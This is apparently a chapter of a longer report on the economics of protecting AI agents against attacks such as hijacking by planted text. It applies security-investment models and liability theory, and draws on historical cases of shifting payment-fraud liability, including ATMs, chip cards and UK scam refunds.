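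Gordon and Loeb also found that the weakest systems aren't always the ones to spend money on. On another of their curves, protecting a very vulnerable system is so expensive that a firm does best to spend nothing extra on it. With a potential loss of $400,000, extra spending pays only if attacks would otherwise succeed roughly 10% to 70% of the time. If almost anyone can trick an agent, a firm might do better to take away its access to money than to buy filters.

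### The 37% limit and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb's most quoted result is that, on both of their families of curves, the best extra spending is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss without it. The shopping app's 216,000 dollars is about 22% of that loss. The maximum on the app's curve is 25%, which it would reach if the expected loss without extra spending were 400,000 dollars.

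*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) showed that the limit holds much more widely, including for a firm that combines independent protections. If one filter lets through 10% of attacks and another lets through 20%, the two together let through 2%. When the firm buys the best-value protections first, each further dollar cuts the remaining losses by at most the same percentage as the dollar before it.

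The 37% follows from that condition. Let *z* be the best level of spending and *r* the losses that remain at that level. The last dollar spent saves one dollar, so it cuts losses by a fraction 1/*r*. Every earlier dollar cut them by at least that fraction, so the original losses were at least *r* × *e*^(*z*/*r*). Spending as a share of the original losses is therefore at most (*z*/*r*) × *e*^(−*z*/*r*). This bound is largest when *z* equals *r*, where it is 1/*e*, or about 37%.

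Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit held for every curve that met their assumptions. Kjell Hausken found exceptions by dropping some of those assumptions, including the one that each extra dollar reduces risk by less than the last. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, later kept all of the assumptions and still found exceptions, in which the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, that amount could approach 100%.

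In Willemson's examples, spending enough removes all or nearly all of the risk. Suppose a million dollars would eliminate the shopping app's losses, and that spending *z* cuts them to *L* × (1 − *z*/1,000,000)². The firm then does best to spend 500,000 dollars, which leaves losses of 250,000. In the examples where the best amount to spend is near 100% of the expected loss, the firm removes almost all of the loss but gains very little, because it spends almost as much as it saves.

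Some protections for agents resemble Willemson's examples more than a series of filters. A redesign such as CaMeL, which stops untrusted text from adding steps to an agent's plan, takes a lot of engineering time before it prevents anything, and then blocks a whole class of attacks. Gordon and Loeb warned that fixed costs can push spending above their limit. But *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a formula identical to one of theirs for AI errors that become rarer with more safety training data. The smooth curve may therefore suit ordinary agent errors better than attacks.

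The 37% limit is still in use, and Active Cyber (2026) describes it as a widely applied benchmark. A deployer shouldn't use it to set a budget for agent security. Even where the limit holds, it applies only to spending beyond a firm's existing protection, and it is a maximum rather than a target.

### Why last year's losses can mislead

All these calculations need an estimate of future losses. Card merchants can usually base theirs on last year's records, because card fraud consists of many small and mostly separate thefts. If a shop takes a million orders and each has an independent 0.2% chance of being fraudulent, it should expect 2,000 frauds and will nearly always see between 1,900 and 2,100. If the number jumps to 2,500, something has changed, and the shop can look for the cause.

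Even card fraud is harder to measure than this suggests. Mattei and Inhofe put merchants' net fraud losses at 0.25% of online sales, while merchants in the Merchant Risk Council's survey reported that 3.5% of the orders they accepted were fraudulent. The surveys cover different merchants, and one counts dollars while the other counts orders, but a fourteenfold gap is still large for a problem that merchants have tracked for decades. Card fraud also comes in bursts, for example when thieves get a new batch of stolen numbers.

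An agent's losses can vary far more from year to year, because many agents share one model. Suppose the shopping app's unprotected losses would be 100,000 dollars in nine years out of ten and 9.1 million dollars in the tenth, when somebody finds a sentence that hijacks every user's agent. The average is still 1 million dollars a year. If protection cuts losses by the same proportion in good and bad years, the best amount to spend on it is still 216,000 dollars.

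In a quiet year, though, the company loses only 100,000 dollars. If it puts that figure into the formula, it gets a best spending level of zero. Five years of records have a 59% chance of containing only quiet years. Spending nothing would save the company 216,000 dollars a year on protection but add an average of 684,000 dollars a year in fraud losses. The company would underinvest even though it bears every loss, and the cause would be a bad forecast rather than its wealth or its contracts.

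*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) adapts the model to attacks that come in bursts, where each attack makes another more likely for a while. The simulated firm faces about 60 attacks a year, but if it assumed the calm-period rate, it would plan for only 27 and spend too little. A firm that raised its spending as attacks arrived did up to 15% better than one that spent at the best constant rate. The advantage shrank to under 3% when the firm started out well protected.

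That result is mildly reassuring for firms that respond quickly, but it comes from a simulation of cyberattacks in general. In the simulation, the average breach costs 10,000 dollars and the firm can add protection between attacks. A deployer may not get that chance. If the shopping app handles 10,000 orders a day at 400 dollars each, and a new attack diverts one in ten, the company loses 400,000 dollars a day. If it learns of the problem only when customers complain about their parcels a week later, it loses 2.8 million dollars.

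Attackers also respond to what a firm does, which Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out. A shop that becomes known for an easily fooled refund agent will attract more people who want to fool it, and better protection can make attackers give up. Suppose the number of attacks on the shopping app falls in proportion to their success rate. Losses are then *L*/(1 + *z*/*k*)², and the best spending drops from 216,000 dollars to about 171,000, which leaves about 136,000 in losses. The company spends less because each dollar prevents more losses, so a small security budget isn't good evidence of underinvestment either.

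A deployer can get a better estimate by asking how much an attacker could take before anyone stopped him. That depends on how many orders the agent handles, how much it may spend on each, how often a determined tester can trick it, and how long the firm takes to notice. Deliberately approving a few suspicious orders, as some card merchants do, would help a deployer count its agent's ordinary errors, but the deployer would learn nothing about attacks that nobody has tried yet. To find those, the firm has to pay people to attack its agent, and it can limit the damage by capping total spending per hour. If the shopping app's agents automatically stopped once their combined orders ran 50,000 dollars above normal for the hour, an attack that caused a sudden surge in orders would hit the limit long before the first parcel arrived. The limit would not stop an attack that replaced dehumidifiers with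 air filters at the same price, because total spending would stay the same.

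## When does accepting losses become underinvestment?

So far, the company behind the shopping app has refunded every customer, so it saved a dollar for each dollar of loss it prevented. Few deployers bear the full cost of their customers' losses. A company that bears only part of it saves less than a dollar for each dollar of loss it prevents, so it will stop buying protection sooner.

### Paying for part of the loss

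Let *s* be the company's loss share. Spending *z* still cuts yearly losses from *L* = $1,000,000 to *L*/(1 + *z*/*k*), with *k* = $100,000, but the company now minimises *z* + *sL*/(1 + *z*/*k*), because it ignores the losses that other people bear. The next dollar of protection saves it (*sL*/*k*)/(1 + *z*/*k*)² dollars, and it stops when that saving falls to one dollar. Its best spending is therefore

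*z* = *k*(√(*sL*/*k*) − 1), or zero if *sL* is below *k*.

| Loss share | Yearly spending on protection | Remaining losses | Cost to the company | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $216,000 | $316,000 | $532,000 | $532,000 |
| 90% | $200,000 | $333,000 | $500,000 | $533,000 |
| 40% | $100,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| 10% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

When the company bears 40% of the losses, it spends less than half of what it would spend on protection if it bore them all. It is $232,000 a year better off, other people lose $300,000, and the total cost rises by $68,000. At 10%, the company spends nothing, because the first dollar of protection would prevent ten dollars of losses but save the company only one, and the total cost rises by $468,000.

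The company makes no mistake in either case. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (US Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) uses the phrase "rational underinvestment" for what firms may do when part of the damage from a cyberattack falls on others.

In general, a firm that bears a share *s* of total losses stops spending when the next dollar prevents 1/*s* dollars of those losses. If it bears 40%, it turns down any protection that prevents less than $2.50 of total losses per dollar spent. Good evidence of underinvestment would therefore be a list of cheap, effective safeguards that a deployer knows about and hasn't bought.

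Total cost barely rises when a deployer bears slightly less than the full loss. When the company's share drops from 100% to 90%, the total cost rises by less than $1,000, because the protection it gives up was barely worth buying. When its share drops from 40% to 10%, the total cost rises by $400,000. So one has to know roughly how much of the losses a deployer escapes, not just that it escapes some.

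Underinvestment can also appear all at once, because a firm either builds a redesign such as CaMeL or doesn't. Suppose the redesign costs $300,000 a year and prevents $900,000 a year in losses. The firm will build it if it bears more than a third of those losses. A firm that bears 40% therefore makes the same choice as one that bears all of them, but a firm that bears 30% doesn't build it, which leaves everyone together $600,000 a year worse off.

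Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, extended the Gordon-Loeb model to include losses to outsiders. They found that counting those losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected external loss, which limits the shortfall. In the 40% case, the external loss without protection is $600,000, so the limit is about $221,000, and the actual shortfall is $116,000. When a firm bears none of the losses, this limit is the same as the original 37% limit, so Willemson's exceptions apply to it too.

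A firm's loss share isn't just the refunds it pays. If the man with the air filters cancels a subscription that would have earned the company $100, the company has a reason to protect him even though it never gives back his $400. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market pressure of this sort adds to the pressure from liability when a product harms the people who buy it, and does much less for outsiders, who have no custom to withdraw. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.)

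Customers can only reward good protection if they know about it. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models a market where clients can't observe how much a firm spends on security. Firms try to signal their spending to attract clients, but still invest too little. Similarly, a shopper choosing between two agents can compare prices and reviews but can't see whether either company screens web pages for hidden text.

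### Do deep pockets cause underinvestment?

Wealth doesn't appear in this formula or the earlier one, so we shouldn't expect a company with billions in the bank to spend too little on prevention just because it can easily absorb a million dollars of fraud. If the company can pay for all the harm and has to, then *s* = 1, and it spends $216,000 whether it owns $100 million or $100 billion.

This result depends on the usual idealised conditions, which Trout lists: everyone is rational and well informed, there are no market failures, and the courts work as intended. Real firms depart from these conditions, sometimes in ways related to their size.

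A small firm may well spend more on preventing accidents than a rich one. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models people and firms that can make an accident less likely by taking care. Those that own just enough to cover the harm take the efficient amount of care if they are indifferent to risk, and Shavell expects them to take more if they dislike it.

A founder who pays for all her agent's losses might count each lost dollar as $1.50, because a bad year could put her company out of business. She would then spend $287,000 on robustness, a third more than the rich company does. Her losses would be lower, at $258,000, but her spending and losses together would come to $13,000 more than the rich company's. The founder would be spending more than the efficient amount, so the gap between the two budgets doesn't show that the rich company is underinvesting.

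### Firms that cannot pay

The founder's caution depends on her being able to pay for the harm. Shavell focuses mainly on judgment-proof firms, which can't pay in full. If someone with $30,000 causes $100,000 of harm, he can lose only $30,000, so he treats the accident as if it caused only $30,000 of harm.

A hypothetical start-up with $10 million in assets runs an agent that pays invoices for other companies. Each year, the agent has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in harm, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. But the start-up can lose only its $10 million, so its own expected loss is $100,000 a year, and it acts as though its loss share were 10%. If protection lowers the chance of disaster along the same curve as before, the start-up spends nothing on it, even though it is legally liable for all the harm.

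With $40 million in assets it would spend $100,000, and with $100 million it would spend the efficient $216,000. Shavell proves more generally that when injurers must pay for any harm they cause, those with very low assets take no care, and above that level care increases with assets.

The same start-up may protect itself properly against everyday fraud, because it can easily refund a few hundred $400 orders and so bears those losses in full. Its limited assets matter only for disasters, which might include a planted sentence that hijacks every copy of its AI agent at once.

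The start-up has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster than to make one less likely. A spending cap that halved the harm from $100 million to $50 million would save the start-up nothing, because it would lose its $10 million either way. The cap would help the start-up only if it kept the harm below $10 million. Shavell's model doesn't cover this case, because the size of the harm is fixed and care affects only its probability.

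A judgment-proof firm may also run an agent that it shouldn't run. Suppose the start-up's agent would earn $300,000 a year before spending on protection or payments for harm. Even with the best protection, protection and harm would together cost $532,000, so society would be better off without the agent. The start-up expects to pay only $100,000, so it launches the agent for an expected profit of $200,000. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

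A negligence rule gives firms a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm, but under a negligence rule it isn't liable if it took as much care as the law requires. If the standard were $216,000 worth of protection, the $10 million start-up would still ignore it, because its expected loss is only $100,000. But any firm with more than $25 million would meet the standard in full. Under strict liability, a firm with $25 million would spend only about $58,000.

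This advantage depends on a court knowing what counts as adequate protection for an AI agent. A negligence rule also doesn't make careful firms pay for the accidents that still happen, so they may run more agents than they should.

The start-up is unlikely to solve the problem by buying insurance. A fair premium for $100 million of cover would be $1 million a year, and $900,000 of that would cover harm the start-up would never have paid for. Shavell shows that a firm with few enough assets will refuse such a policy even if it is risk-averse. His later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), examines rules that would require firms to hold a minimum level of assets or buy liability cover.

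A very large firm can be in a similar position if it expects the government to rescue it. Trout calls this charity hazard. The expected bailout limits what the firm can lose, much as thin assets do.

### When wealth still matters

A firm's capacity to absorb losses can make underinvestment worse once something else has lowered its share of those losses. Suppose a rich company and the cautious founder each bear 40% of their agents' losses. The rich company isn't worried about losing its money and spends $100,000 on robustness. The founder counts each dollar she loses as $1.50, so she acts as though her share were 60% and spends $145,000, which is closer to the efficient $216,000. Her worry about her own money incidentally protects other people too.

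A firm can have a loss share of 40% even when the law makes it fully liable, because some harms are never traced or claimed. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate injurers who can't pay from injurers who aren't caught. Earlier writers had used "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" for both. The distinction matters for large deployers, which can nearly always pay. Someone who loses $3 on a bogus licence key won't sue, and a seller who loses an order because of a planted review may never find out. If victims claim for only 40% of the harm, the deployer doesn't pay for the other 60%, however much money it has.

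Large firms can also lower their share of losses by setting the contract terms. In the example, moving 60% of the losses onto merchants saves the company $232,000 a year and costs the merchants $300,000. If the merchants paid the company $250,000 to take the losses back, both sides would gain. A few big retailers might manage such a bargain, but thousands of small shops that must accept a platform's standard terms or leave probably can't. A start-up that needs the shops more than they need it would have trouble imposing such terms.

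Moving a loss to merchants isn't always harmful. Economists often want to place a loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent it most cheaply. If a shop can spot and cancel a suspicious order for a few cents, it makes sense to give the shop a reason to do so. But several parties can usually help prevent a loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to agents and warns that any party not exposed to the loss will underinvest in the part it controls. It adds that a contract between a deployer and a model provider does nothing for the person harmed.

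Splitting the loss evenly between the deployer and the merchant doesn't solve underinvestment, because each then turns down any protection that prevents less than two dollars of harm per dollar spent.

A deployer that covers all its own and its customers' losses may still impose costs on others, because thieves can use the stolen money to attack someone else. If each stolen dollar funds attacks that cost other firms 25 cents, the efficient spending on protection rises from $216,000 to $254,000, but the deployer still spends $216,000. A small firm that lost this much every year might have to switch its agent off, but a rich firm can absorb the losses, and so keep funding thieves, for a long time.

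In a big company, the managers who buy protection may not see the losses, whereas a founder who approves every refund herself would notice them much sooner. Refunds might come out of the customer-service budget, with only a fifth of them labelled as agent failures. A security team that counted only that fifth would spend $41,000 on protection, and the company would pay $749,000 a year in protection and losses instead of $532,000. The shareholders bear that cost, so the company could gain by keeping better records.

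### When firms also choose how widely to deploy

The calculations so far take the agent's workload as given. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, lets a firm choose how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security at the same time. The firm's profit is

(*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2 − [*α*/(*α* + *d*)] × *λαθ* − *d*

Here *α* is how widely the firm deploys AI, *d* is its spending on security, *θ* is the AI's capability, and *μ* is how well the firm has organised itself to use AI. The first term is the gain from deployment, and the second is the growing cost of fitting AI into more of the business. The fraction in square brackets is the chance of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with security spending. A breach causes damage of *λαθ*, where *λ* is how severe breaches are in the firm's line of work.

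Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI wider access and more authority before building the controls to contain it, so in this argument damage rises with capability. Choi acknowledges that this part of the argument would fail if a firm could use a better model without giving it more authority.

For a given amount of deployment, the firm's best security spending is *α*(√(*λθ*) − 1), or zero if *λθ* is below 1. This is the loss-share formula with *α* in place of *k* and *λθ* in place of *sL*/*k*. Choi then adds outside losses by assuming that every dollar of breach damage to the firm comes with *e* dollars of damage to others, which makes the firm's loss share 1/(1 + *e*).

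The table compares a firm's choices with those of a planner who counts everyone's losses, with *θ* and *μ* both set to 2. Choi scaled *λ* from IBM's figures on breach costs and picked the outside losses for illustration. The planner's figures follow from Choi's formulas. All choices are in the model's own units.

| Industry | Outside loss per dollar of the firm's loss | Firm: deployment | Firm: security spending | Planner: deployment | Planner: security spending |
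|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $0.30 | 2.62 | 0.50 | 2.28 | 0.82 |
| Financial services | $1.00 | 1.84 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Healthcare | $1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In all three industries the firm deploys more AI than the planner would, and the gap is much wider in financial services than in retail. In retail, the planner spends more on security in total than the firm does. In financial services the planner spends less in total because it deploys less than a third as much AI, though it spends about twice as much on each unit of deployment. A bank could therefore have a larger security budget than the planner would want and still put outsiders at too much risk.

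A regulator might be able to limit deployment but not set security spending. Choi finds that such a regulator should cut deployment even further, to 2.26 in retail and 0.26 in financial services, because each remaining unit is still poorly protected.

Outside losses also change how a firm should respond to a better model. Choi's main result is that when breaches are severe, greater capability can lead a firm to deploy less AI, because its security costs grow faster than its productivity. With *λ* above 1, this happens until capability, *θ*, reaches *λ*. When the planner counts outside losses, this turning point rises to (1 + *e*)*λ*. In the financial services example, capability is 2, and the turning point is 1.25 for the firm and 2.5 for the planner. A slightly better model would therefore lead the firm to deploy more AI, while the planner would deploy less.

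The model covers one firm over one period, with no competitors, and its attackers don't react to what the firm does. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) drops the last assumption by letting the attacker respond to the defender's investment in finding and repairing weaknesses. Depending on the costs, the defender does best to add no protection, to add some and accept continued attacks, or to spend enough that attacking is no longer worthwhile. If deterrence requires a minimum level of spending, a deployer with a low loss share may spend less than that, and even a small shortfall would let the attacks continue.

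### When one firm's checking helps others

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) examine a different kind of protection, checking what agents have done. They expect AI to make work cheap to produce, but they expect checking to stay expensive because it requires experienced people and some mistakes take years to show up.

In the model, the harm depends on how much work agents do, how much of it goes unchecked and how often it departs from what people wanted. For example, if 40% of $100 million worth of work goes unchecked and 5% of that is wrong, $2 million of faulty work gets through. Each deployer chooses how much to check. It pays the full cost of its own checking, which rises faster the more it checks, but bears only a fraction of the social cost of the harm.

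A deployer stops adding checks when the cost of a little more checking equals the deployer's share of the harm it would prevent. A social planner would count all the harm, so a deployer that bears only part of it checks too little. The size of the shortfall depends on the costs. If the cost of checking rises with the square of effort and each unit of effort prevents the same amount of harm, a deployer checks in proportion to its share of the harm, so one that bears 40% of the harm does 40% of the checking it should.

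This fraction isn't quite the loss share *s*, because Catalini and colleagues assume that one deployer's checking also helps the others by producing tools, precedents and knowledge about how agents fail. Suppose an hour of checking costs $50 and prevents $30 of a firm's own losses and $30 of other firms' losses. The hour prevents $60 of losses in total, but a firm that bears all the harm from its own agent would still skip it, because the firm would save only $30. Full liability for one's own failures may therefore leave some underinvestment, particularly in research on new attacks, which any deployer can use once somebody publishes it.

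More reassuringly, the model implies that a deployer with more agents will pay for more checking, because it has more to lose, as long as it bears some of the harm. It will pay for less if its agents are better behaved, which is sensible if they really are. Catalini and colleagues worry that firms will misjudge how well their agents behave by using AI to check AI. If both systems miss the same errors, the firm can record more checking while more faulty work gets through.

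They also describe a market in which wealth improves protection. They expect companies that must pay for failures to compete by guaranteeing their agents' work. Customers will believe a guarantee only if the company has a strong balance sheet, and making the guarantee gives the company a strong reason to check the work.

Neither Choi nor Catalini and colleagues test whether rich deployers protect their agents less well than poor ones. Choi's model puts no limit on what the firm can pay, and Catalini and colleagues discuss balance sheets but leave them out of their equations. They present their liability analysis as a sketch, with a full treatment to come, and don't estimate anyone's loss share. Choi uses no data beyond the breach costs and notes that no dataset records how much more authority firms give to more capable AI. Both models also leave out a separate model developer, which Tsoy's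 model includes.

Testing the claim about deep pockets would require deployers with similar contract terms but very different balance sheets. Testing the effect of insulation would require deployers of similar wealth, only some of which refund their users. In both tests, the useful measure would be protection per order, because a firm that runs more agents will usually have a bigger security budget whether or not it protects them well.

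## What happened to security when earlier payment liability moved?

In theory, a firm that bears less of a loss spends less on preventing it. AI agents are too new for a good test of this, but banks and card networks have moved fraud losses from one party to another several times, and what happened gives some idea of how deployers might respond.

### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

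If a customer denies making a cash withdrawal, either the customer or the bank must bear the loss. American banks had to refund the money unless they could prove that the customer was responsible. British banks in the 1980s and early 1990s often refused, arguing that their systems were secure and the customer must be at fault. But even by the banks' own figure of one error in 34,000 transactions, about 30,000 of Britain's billion or so withdrawals a year would have been faulty.

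When British customers sued as a group, the banks admitted in 1993 that the law required them to prove a customer had authorised a withdrawal, and that an entry on their own computer wasn't proof. But the banks held the technical evidence, and an ordinary customer had little chance of getting it. In Great Yarmouth, a taxi driver was accused of stealing £50 from a colleague whose account showed a withdrawal she hadn't made. The bank insisted that its system was secure, then backed down when the defence asked to see the evidence.

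In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson traced most frauds on retail banking systems to implementation errors and management failures, and few to clever attacks on the encryption. He was an expert witness when 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million. His *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015) lists some of the banks' mistakes. The banks wrote the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number, so a thief could put a stranger's account number on his own card and withdraw the stranger's money with his own PIN. They also printed full account numbers on receipts, so a thief who watched someone type a PIN and picked up the receipt could forge a card.

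The comparison became famous as a story about incentives, in which British banks took less care because they could refuse to pay. The mistakes fit that story, since avoiding one by leaving a few digits off a receipt would have cost almost nothing. The size of the claim fits too. Two million pounds is about £150,000 per bank, which any of them could have paid easily, so their protection came from being able to refuse the claim.

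But the two countries also differed in their machines, their criminals and their customers' habits, and nobody can properly compare their fraud rates because banks keep their failures secret. Secrecy may also explain some of the carelessness, since Anderson notes that designers rarely found out how earlier systems had failed. A bank that paid for every loss might still have made some of the same mistakes.

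### Chip cards in American shops

The American chip-card liability shift of October 2015 is a clearer case, because the card networks changed the rule on a known date. A magnetic strip carries the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it has a working card. A chip produces different data for each payment, so a copy is useless at a terminal that reads chips.

Before the shift, the bank that issued a card usually paid when someone used a counterfeit of it in a shop. Shops chose the terminals but had little to gain from better ones, and banks had little reason to pay for chip cards that few terminals could read. Hayashi, Moore and Sullivan, in *The Economics of Retail Payments Security* (2015), describe payment security as a jointly produced good, meaning that the effect of one party's effort depends on what the others do. Each party may wait for the others to move first, or skip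 a useful defence because another party has one.

Under the new rule, if a thief copied a chip card's magnetic stripe and used the copy at a terminal that couldn't read chips, the shop's bank bore the loss and would normally pass it on to the shop. The issuer still paid if its card had no chip, or if both the issuer and the shop had upgraded. Suppose a chip terminal costs a shop $300 a year and would prevent $500 of counterfeit fraud. Installing it would have saved the shop nothing before the shift, but would save it $500 afterwards. A shop with only $100 of counterfeit fraud would still keep its old terminal, which is the efficient choice.

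The rule also gave banks a reason to issue chip cards while few terminals could read them. A bank that did so no longer had to pay for counterfeits at shops that hadn't upgraded. Banks and shops now each risked fraud losses if they waited for the other to upgrade.

Shops installed the terminals, and counterfeiting fell where they did. It is harder to say how much of the fall came from the liability rule. The technology would have stopped counterfeits no matter who bore the losses, and banks and shops might have adopted it anyway, though probably later. An argument over control of the chip also affected when it was adopted. American debit cards must work on at least two unaffiliated networks, and Visa and Mastercard part-owned the company behind the chip standard. According to Hayashi and colleagues, rival debit networks could use the standard only after a long debate and a series of separate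 agreements.

The chip doesn't protect a purchase when the buyer types a card number into a website, and fraud moved to online sales. Some of the growth in online fraud would have happened anyway as people bought more online. In Britain, which adopted chip cards about a decade earlier, payments made without the physical card accounted for £423.5 million of losses in 2025, or 71% of all fraud on British cards, according to Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026).

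Chips didn't guarantee a country a low loss rate either. *Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms* (Creti and Verdier, 2011) reproduces figures from before the American shift. Britain, which used chips, lost 9.12 cents per $100 of card spending, and the United States, which still mostly used magnetic strips, lost 9.2 cents. France lost 5 cents and Spain 2.24.

The move online also changed who paid. Issuers had borne most counterfeit losses in shops, but merchants bear most losses from online fraud. So if a thief switched from forging cards to online fraud, the issuer was better off even though the thief stole as much as before.

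### Why banks were slow to check online buyers

A card issuer knows its cardholder's phone number, address and spending habits, so it is well placed to check whether an online buyer is genuine. Yet Hayashi and colleagues found in 2015 that many American issuers weren't actively taking part in these checks, partly because they didn't bear most of the losses. Merchants had a stronger reason to check but knew much less about the buyer.

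Hayashi and colleagues suspect a similar problem with stolen card data. A merchant's bank is responsible for making sure the merchant follows the industry's data-security standard, but the merchant generally pays if thieves break in. They suggest merchants' banks might supervise more thoroughly if they shared the cost.

Card networks let merchants shift fraud losses to card issuers through a scheme called 3-D Secure. The issuer checks the buyer's identity during an online purchase and becomes liable for fraud on every payment that goes through the scheme. This gives merchants a reason to adopt the scheme and issuers a reason to make the check effective.

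The offer wasn't attractive enough to make strong authentication normal in the United States by 2015. The most likely reason is that merchants feared losing customers. Suppose a shop makes $10 on a $100 order and loses 25 cents per order to fraud, the average rate in Datos Insights' merchant survey. 3-D Secure could remove all of that loss and still leave the shop worse off if the extra step drove away more than one buyer in 40. Hayashi and colleagues also observe that once people trust a payment method enough to use it, they tend to care more about convenience than security, and that competing providers may put growth first while trying to win users.

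This is weaker evidence than the chip-card shift, because it concerns something that issuers didn't do, and they may have had other reasons, such as the revenue they too would have lost from abandoned purchases. But it suggests that moving a loss has little effect when the party that has to act can decline the offer.

### Do card networks choose the right rule?

In these card examples, private networks decided how banks and merchants shared the losses. Creti and Verdier ask whether a profit-seeking network would divide the losses the way a social planner would.

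The model has one payment network, which charges fees to consumers and merchants. A fraudster gets hold of a payment with probability *x*. The merchant detects the fraud with probability *q*, which rises with the amount it spends on detection. An undetected fraud costs *L*. Public law sets the consumer's share of that loss, and the network chooses the merchant's share, *a*, and bears the rest. If consumers bear nothing, the merchant expects to lose *a* × *x* × (1 − *q*) × *L* per payment, and it spends on detection until another cent of spending reduces that expected loss by only a cent.

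A higher share therefore makes merchants more careful, but it also makes cards more expensive to accept, so some merchants stop accepting them. Suppose fraud would cost an average of $1 per payment with no detection, and detecting a fraction *q* of it costs *q*² dollars. A merchant that bears a share *a* of the losses then minimizes its total cost by choosing *q* = *a*/2.

| Merchant's share of the loss | Fraud detected | Cost of detection | Remaining fraud | Merchant pays | Network pays |
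|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 4¢ | 80¢ | 36¢ | 48¢ |
| 100% | 50% | 25¢ | 50¢ | 75¢ | 0¢ |

Moving the whole loss to the merchant raises the merchant's cost by 39 cents per payment and saves the network 48 cents. The network can cut the merchant's fee by 39 cents, keep the merchant and still gain 9 cents, which equals the fall in total cost. This helps explain Creti and Verdier's main result that, when consumers bear none of the loss and merchants' spending always improves detection, the network's most profitable rule is also the best one for society.

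That result fails in several realistic cases. If merchants' efforts don't improve detection, the network can still use liability to extract money from them. If both the network and the merchants can invest in protection, the network may make merchants bear more of the loss than a planner would, to recover the benefit they get from its spending. The result also fails if merchants dislike risk, and Creti and Verdier warn that such merchants may not spend more when their share of the loss rises.

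In the model, merchants can prevent a fraud by checking who the buyer is. Creti and Verdier say that preventing data breaches and phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into revealing private details, depends on the network's investment instead. To a merchant, a hijacked shopping agent looks more like phishing, because the order is normal, the card details are valid, and the planted text may be on a page the merchant has never seen.

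The model also leaves out deterrence and harm to third parties, which both matter for agents. The chance of attack is fixed, so better detection doesn't discourage criminals, and only the consumer, the merchant and the network can suffer losses. A network that set the ideal rule for those three would still have no reason to protect anyone else.

### Britain makes banks refund people who were tricked

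The best evidence comes from Britain, where the payments regulator changed the liability rule for an entire market and then commissioned a study of the results. The rule covers authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending him money by bank transfer. The payment passes the bank's security checks because the real customer made it.

Before the change, refunds depended on a voluntary code. In 2023, banks that had signed it refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, while most of the others refunded 17%. The bank that received the stolen money generally paid nothing, even though the criminal was using one of its accounts.

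Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. The cap covers more than 99% of eligible claims. Firms may deduct up to £100, and they can refuse customers who ignored warnings or otherwise took too little care, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover international payments, transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a person's own accounts.

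Suppose a scammer takes £1,000 from a customer whose bank already refunded such losses in full. The rule cuts that bank's cost from £1,000 to £500 and raises the receiving bank's from nothing to £500. If the sending bank had refunded nobody, its cost would also rise from nothing to £500. The rule therefore gave every firm a new reason to stop criminals using its accounts, and gave firms outside the code a new reason to protect their own customers. Banks that already gave full refunds had, if anything, slightly less to gain from stopping outgoing scams.

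The firms responded roughly as these incentives suggest. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that members of the old code mostly refined their existing controls, while non-members more often built new ones. At one non-member, the chief executive led a review of the firm's defences. The firm then added machine-learning models, better monitoring of incoming money and a way to hold risky payments, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast. A code member said that, without the rule, it wouldn't have made major changes to catch criminals' accounts while another large project was under way.

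The monthly value of scams was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per million pounds sent. Hayashi and colleagues point out that banks often have reason to understate fraud, so it helps that Frontier Economics had data from a mandatory request to 23 firms, which handled 95% of the market.

Every firm came under the rule at the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Frontier Economics instead looked at whether fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%, and some didn't improve.

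That pattern is good evidence but not proof. A firm that has a bad year tends to do better in the next one even if it changes nothing, because part of its bad figure was bad luck. Firms outside the code may also have had less developed defences and would have caught up anyway. Still, a fall of more than half at all five of the worst firms is unlikely to be luck alone, and several firms told Frontier Economics that the cost of refunds had led them to invest.

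Firms spent an estimated £31 million to £42 million more a year on preventing fraud. If that spending caused the whole £73 million fall in losses, each pound prevented between £1.70 and £2.40 of losses. We would expect this if banks had been turning down worthwhile protection while their customers bore much of the loss, though an average doesn't show whether the last pound was also worth spending.

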